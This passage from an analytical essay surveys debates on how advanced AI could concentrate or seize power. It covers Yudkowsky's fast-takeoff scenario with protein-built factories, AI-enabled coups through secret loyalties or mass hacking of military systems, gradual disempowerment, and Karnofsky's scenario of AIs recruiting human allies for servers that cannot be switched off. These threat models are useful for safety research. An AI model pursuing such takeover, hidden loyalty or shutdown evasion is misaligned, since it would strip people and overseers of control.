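Yudkowsky's local scenario takes the second route, with the leading AI shutting down its competitors or restricting their growth before they can match it. To explain how it gets the physical means, he describes an AI that emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within three days. The AI uses the proteins to build molecular factories, then uses the factories to build much faster computers. His argument for control therefore depends on a technology for building things much faster than ordinary construction allows, as well as on a fast takeoff and a single leader. Without that technology, the leader would have the best software, but other people would own most of the chips, factories and weapons.

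Those other people might also react if they could see the lead. Governments could break up the leading company, take it over or demand that it share its methods, and Hanson lists antitrust law among the things that narrow leads. But governments would need to know about the lead in time, and much of the evidence about the pace of research at Anthropic is secret.

Humanity could also lose control without any project pulling ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out that a distributed takeoff might be distributed only among AIs, because new ways of thinking can't be installed in a human brain. He compared people in such a world to North Korea, a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. An outsider could slip across the border and open a shop there, but would earn more by investing almost anywhere else. He expected AIs to invest in one another rather than in people for the same reason, unless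 some of them specifically wanted to help.

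## What this means for who ends up with power

If the critics are right that power comes from institutions and cooperation, who ends up with power depends largely on who controls the institutions that run on AI. An AI working inside a bank, a ministry or an army might never have to defeat anyone, because it would already be part of a powerful organisation.

What an AI could do in society depends on its affordances, the things society allows it to do, such as own property, sign contracts, hold office or give orders. Grace pointed out that people may grant AI systems few of these. She also doubts that the systems will generally receive wages, since they presumably don't need pay to motivate them. If a law firm's AI does the work of a thousand lawyers, the clients' fees go to the firm, so the AI can't save that money to fund a takeover.

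Grace's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will become powerful simply by being good at their jobs, but their owners could still gain power from the income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that workers have received around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. If AI did most of their work, much of that money would go to whoever owned the AI. Denying AI systems an income would therefore not prevent power concentration, in which a few people, organisations or AI systems gain control that others can no longer check.

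### Authority on loan

An AI doesn't need legal rights of its own if it can use someone else's. For example, a personal agent, an AI program that acts for one user, can send emails and buy things in the user's name if the user connects an email account and a bank card.

Users can take this authority back by disconnecting their accounts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats that ability as the difference between delegation and disempowerment. People routinely let others make decisions for them while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. They become permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

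By that standard, personal agents are a form of delegation. They could become harder to give up if shops, employers and tax offices came to expect everyone to have one. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the need to hire a lawyer to deal with the courts. Even then, the agents might gain little. If millions of agents slightly favoured one airline, the company that ran them could charge that airline for it.

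### Ruling without other people's consent

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group could use AI to seize power without this kind of help. In *Extreme power concentration*, a careers guide for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the think tank Forethought observes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable, but with enough AI workers they might not have to persuade anyone.

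The protection these people provide depends on how many of them a plot needs. Suppose each member of a plot has a 2 per cent chance of warning the authorities, independently of the others. A plot with 200 members then has less than a 2 per cent chance of staying secret, while a plot with 10 members has an 82 per cent chance. If AI could do the work of the other 190, it would remove most of the risk of exposure.

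Hadshar describes three ways plotters might gain control of a military's AI systems. The government might train the systems to obey a particular leader instead of the law, so the leader could order them to carry out a coup. Someone at an AI company might train a secret loyalty into the systems, which would hide it during testing and perhaps pass it on to later systems they helped build. Or a group much better at hacking than its opponents might break into many systems at once and turn them against the government or switch them off. The plotters might not need many systems, since a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

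The plotters' advantage would be largest if nobody else had AI as good as theirs. Hadshar notes that companies already use some models they haven't released. She thinks access to the best ones could become very limited if models grew more dangerous or the market became less competitive. Keeping the strongest models inside companies would make it harder for criminals to misuse them, but would leave a few people with abilities that no outsider could match or easily examine.

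One reply is that automated armies could be harder to turn against a government than human ones. Soldiers differ, so a plotter can look for the units most likely to join. Copies of one AI would probably all respond to an illegal order in the same way, so if their developer had successfully trained them to refuse it, the plotter would find no disloyal unit. A single decision about training would then replace thousands of soldiers' decisions about whether to obey. This would protect a country well if its parliament and courts could inspect the training, but very badly if only the president or the AI company could.

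Governments could also divide control of AI, as many already do with their armed forces. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research which found that dividing armed forces makes it harder to seize power, but argues that the same approach will work with AI only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Suppose a government could respond to a coup by sending orders over the telephone network, having a cloud computing company shut down the hijacked systems, or switching to a second AI supplier that uses the same cloud company. Anyone who controlled the telephone network and the cloud company could block all three responses.

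A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter under the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that using AI to take over a country would make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself, because the plotter couldn't easily use people to control it. This risk might discourage a careful plotter, but it doesn't make the public any safer from a careless one, who might go ahead and then lose power to the AI.

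*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autonomous agents might break the law and undermine the regime from abroad, while automation leaves more citizens unemployed and angry. Both could happen, but angry citizens are most dangerous to a ruler when the police and army hesitate to attack them, and an automated force might not hesitate.

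None of this requires godlike AI, and some of it may not even require AI that works well. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems used under different kinds of government and finds that they can support authoritarianism in similar ways. Officials put everyone's data in one place, rely too much on automated decisions and leave gaps in oversight. According to the study, these features don't necessarily involve accurate or advanced systems. A government that wants to frighten its critics may not mind if its software sometimes identifies the wrong person.

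Control of one government would still fall well short of control of the world, as Hadshar acknowledges. No existing institution makes all the important decisions, and no company earns even 1 per cent of the world's income. The plotters would then have to dominate other countries, whose governments would have seen what happened.

### When automated firms win

A group could also become powerful without breaking any laws. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary markets. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why they might, besides the ease of copying an AI. Employers have to pay human workers a minimum wage, keep them safe and contribute to their social security, but they have few such duties towards software. Firms that check every decision may also be slower than firms that don't.

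People's expectations could speed up the change. A student who thinks that AI will soon read medical scans has less reason to spend ten years learning to read them. Hospitals would then find it harder to hire radiologists and would have more reason to buy the AI.

Automated firms could take over most of an economy within a few decades by growing at ordinary rates. Suppose they start with 1 per cent of it and grow by 30 per cent a year, while all other firms grow by 2 per cent. After 19 years, the automated firms would account for half the economy. The other firms would be nearly 50 per cent larger than when they started, so their owners might not feel they had lost anything.

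In practice, other firms would use AI too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. Grace thinks a person with good AI tools might do almost as well as an autonomous AI on large and important tasks, where the time spent consulting a tool hardly matters. If so, firms run by AI would win more slowly, and people would have longer to respond.

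Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubts that competition will push people out of important decisions. In a 2024 paper, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that organisations might have to cut back on human checks or lose to rivals that did. Lee replies in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* that banks, hospitals and aircraft makers could already work much faster if they dropped some of their reviews, but they keep them because a serious mistake would be worse than the delay. An AI might design a factory in five minutes, but builders would still take months or years to finish it, so spending a few weeks studying the plans would add relatively little to the total time.

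Lee's argument works best where acting on a decision takes a long time. It is less convincing for share trading, online advertising or defence against hackers, where software can act on a decision at once and anyone who took a week to review it would lose. Reviews can also become a formality. Lee says he got tired of approving a programming agent's commands, which he often didn't understand, and gave it blanket permission for many of them. He thinks it is better to restrict what an agent can reach. A commenter replies that restrictions fail if the agent can hack its way out, and that human approval fails if the agent can talk people into giving it.

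Even if automated firms stay under human control, very few people may control them. Lee's methods keep an AI obedient to whoever runs the organisation, including the owner of a dominant company. The usual answer is that voters can tax and regulate the owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives this answer in defence of its proposal for A-corps, legal entities that would make it possible to identify AI agents and hold them liable. In response to the possible objection that A-corps could come to control a large part of the economy, the paper argues that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, that governments could redistribute them to people who lose their jobs, and that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

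### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the vote would be enough. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these systems can't run without people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and the customer has money because somebody needs the customer's work too.

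Governments depend on people in the same way. They need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out policies. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive to their citizens. A government that needs skilled workers has reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has reason to give them political rights. If a government got its money from taxes on AI profits and its security from machines, it would have less reason to do either.

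They also expect losses of influence in one area to cause losses in others. Suppose voters want to protect jobs from automation. Companies that profit from automation could use the money to lobby politicians and pay for media that favour it. If the law then changed in their favour, they would make more money and could buy more influence. This could happen even if each company were only trying to keep up with its rivals and no AI wanted power.

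Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The researchers compare these people to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on a system they neither understand nor influence.

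Oil-rich countries provide a rough test of the claim about governments. Saudi Arabia gets much of its revenue from oil rather than from taxing its people's work, and it has never been a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the 1960s and has remained one. Dependence on taxpayers therefore can't be the only thing that keeps governments responsive, and strong institutions can survive when a government has a large income from other sources. The test is incomplete, though, because Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

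Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the best case against this picture. He objects that it includes feedback that makes things worse but leaves out feedback that could counteract it. In his view, people would notice what was happening to them and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over the use of AI. Jedlička thinks many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

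He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a stronger tradition of protecting workers, while China's Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies use the technology. If a few large countries kept people in important jobs, humanity as a whole would not be disempowered.

Jedlička is right that people probably wouldn't lose power without resisting. But resistance can fail, as it did for the machine-breakers. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI largely because the studios still needed them to write scripts. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who no longer needs the workers. These examples suggest that resistance would work much better before people lost their bargaining power than after.

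People might also not want to resist. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar imagines an America where elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. Most people are happy because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and influences what everyone else believes. Hadshar said that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that it isn't clear they would work against vast numbers of fast AI workers. Unlike Jedlička's protesters, most of whom have lost jobs or freedoms they can complain about, these voters may not miss the power they have lost until they want to change course.

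### A plural and competitive economy

In an earlier article for Understanding AI, Lee predicted a "pluralistic and competitive economy" not too different from today's, rather than one AI taking over the world. One of his reasons is that much valuable knowledge is in the private databases and the heads of people at millions of organisations, not on the internet. A car maker's AI would know things that a bank's AI didn't, and no single system could easily collect all of this knowledge.

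Readers of the article discussed whether an AI could persuade people to hand over this knowledge. One replied that people mostly trust those they know and have met, and that an AI starts with no friends. Employees would also get suspicious if a stranger began asking them all oddly specific questions. That seems right for a stranger, but it is less reassuring about an AI that already works for the company and reads its files as part of its job.

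In *Two AI futures to choose from*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that a plural world would be safer than one with a single ruling AI, because many people and organisations could check one another. He thinks history supports this, since plural societies have lasted and have done the most for people's freedom and well-being. In his view, anyone who says AI is too dangerous for such a world should have to provide extremely strong evidence.

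Hadshar worries that power won't stay spread out, but she lists several practical reasons to expect that it will. AI development might come to depend less on enormous training runs that few companies can afford, which would let more competitors in. Competition might keep giving ordinary customers access to better and better models. AI could also make government more transparent and help more people take part in its decisions. Almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, because they could lose out to a rival.

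The AI researcher Beren Millidge examines what would keep such a world stable in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). The leading projects would have to be close enough that none could use its lead to cripple the others. Attacking couldn't be much easier than defending, or one rogue AI might do enormous damage before the rest could react. And enough of the AIs would have to be aligned. Under these conditions, society could contain a few dangerous AIs the way it contains criminals, who don't usually gain control of a country. Developers could also learn from mistakes with one AI when building the next, instead of having to get everything right the first time.

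Millidge also describes how a plural world could go wrong. An AI that devotes effort to helping people has less left for its own growth than one that doesn't. If AIs compete for energy and computers for long enough, the less helpful ones may outnumber the rest. Companies and governments could slow this by refusing to buy from AIs that neglect people, but only while the AIs needed customers.

### Whether a balance of power would protect people

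The argument that AIs will check one another depends on their staying rivals. As Karnofsky argued, it fails if AIs have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate against humans. His Cold Takes essay compares this to a revolution. People who hate their government mostly avoid hopeless attacks on it, so a country can look peaceful until they see a chance to act together. Fighting can then start very quickly. AI systems might similarly do their jobs well for years while people gave them control over more and more.

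In his scenario, the AIs would still need somewhere to run where no one could switch them off. They might use threats, money or promises of good treatment later to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property for them. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might find it hard to see what was going on.

Karnofsky's reply is sound if its two conditions hold, but research on coups suggests they are hard to meet. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, whether soldiers go along with a coup depends partly on how much support they expect it to have. An AI invited to join an uprising would face a similar choice. If it joined and the others didn't, its developer would probably shut it down or retrain it, so it might do better to report the plan. Copies of one model could coordinate more easily than soldiers do, since each could predict the others'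 choices by considering its own. AIs from rival companies would be less able to predict each other, and anyone who caught them discussing an uprising could raise the alarm.

The experiments with teams of agents also suggest that AIs don't cooperate easily, although they didn't test AIs with a common aim that set them against people. For now, the balance-of-power argument has more support than Karnofsky's reply, though mostly because nobody has seen AIs with the goals he describes.

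A balance of power among AIs could also fail to protect most people, even without a conspiracy. In the late nineteenth century, the European powers competed with one another and none could dominate the rest. They invited no African rulers to the Berlin conference of 1884 and 1885, where they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. The balance protected the European powers from each other but did very little for people outside it. Rival AIs, or the rival companies that own them, could likewise keep one another in check while most people lost their influence. To benefit from such a balance, people would need something the rivals couldn't do without, or AIs of their own that were strong enough to affect it.
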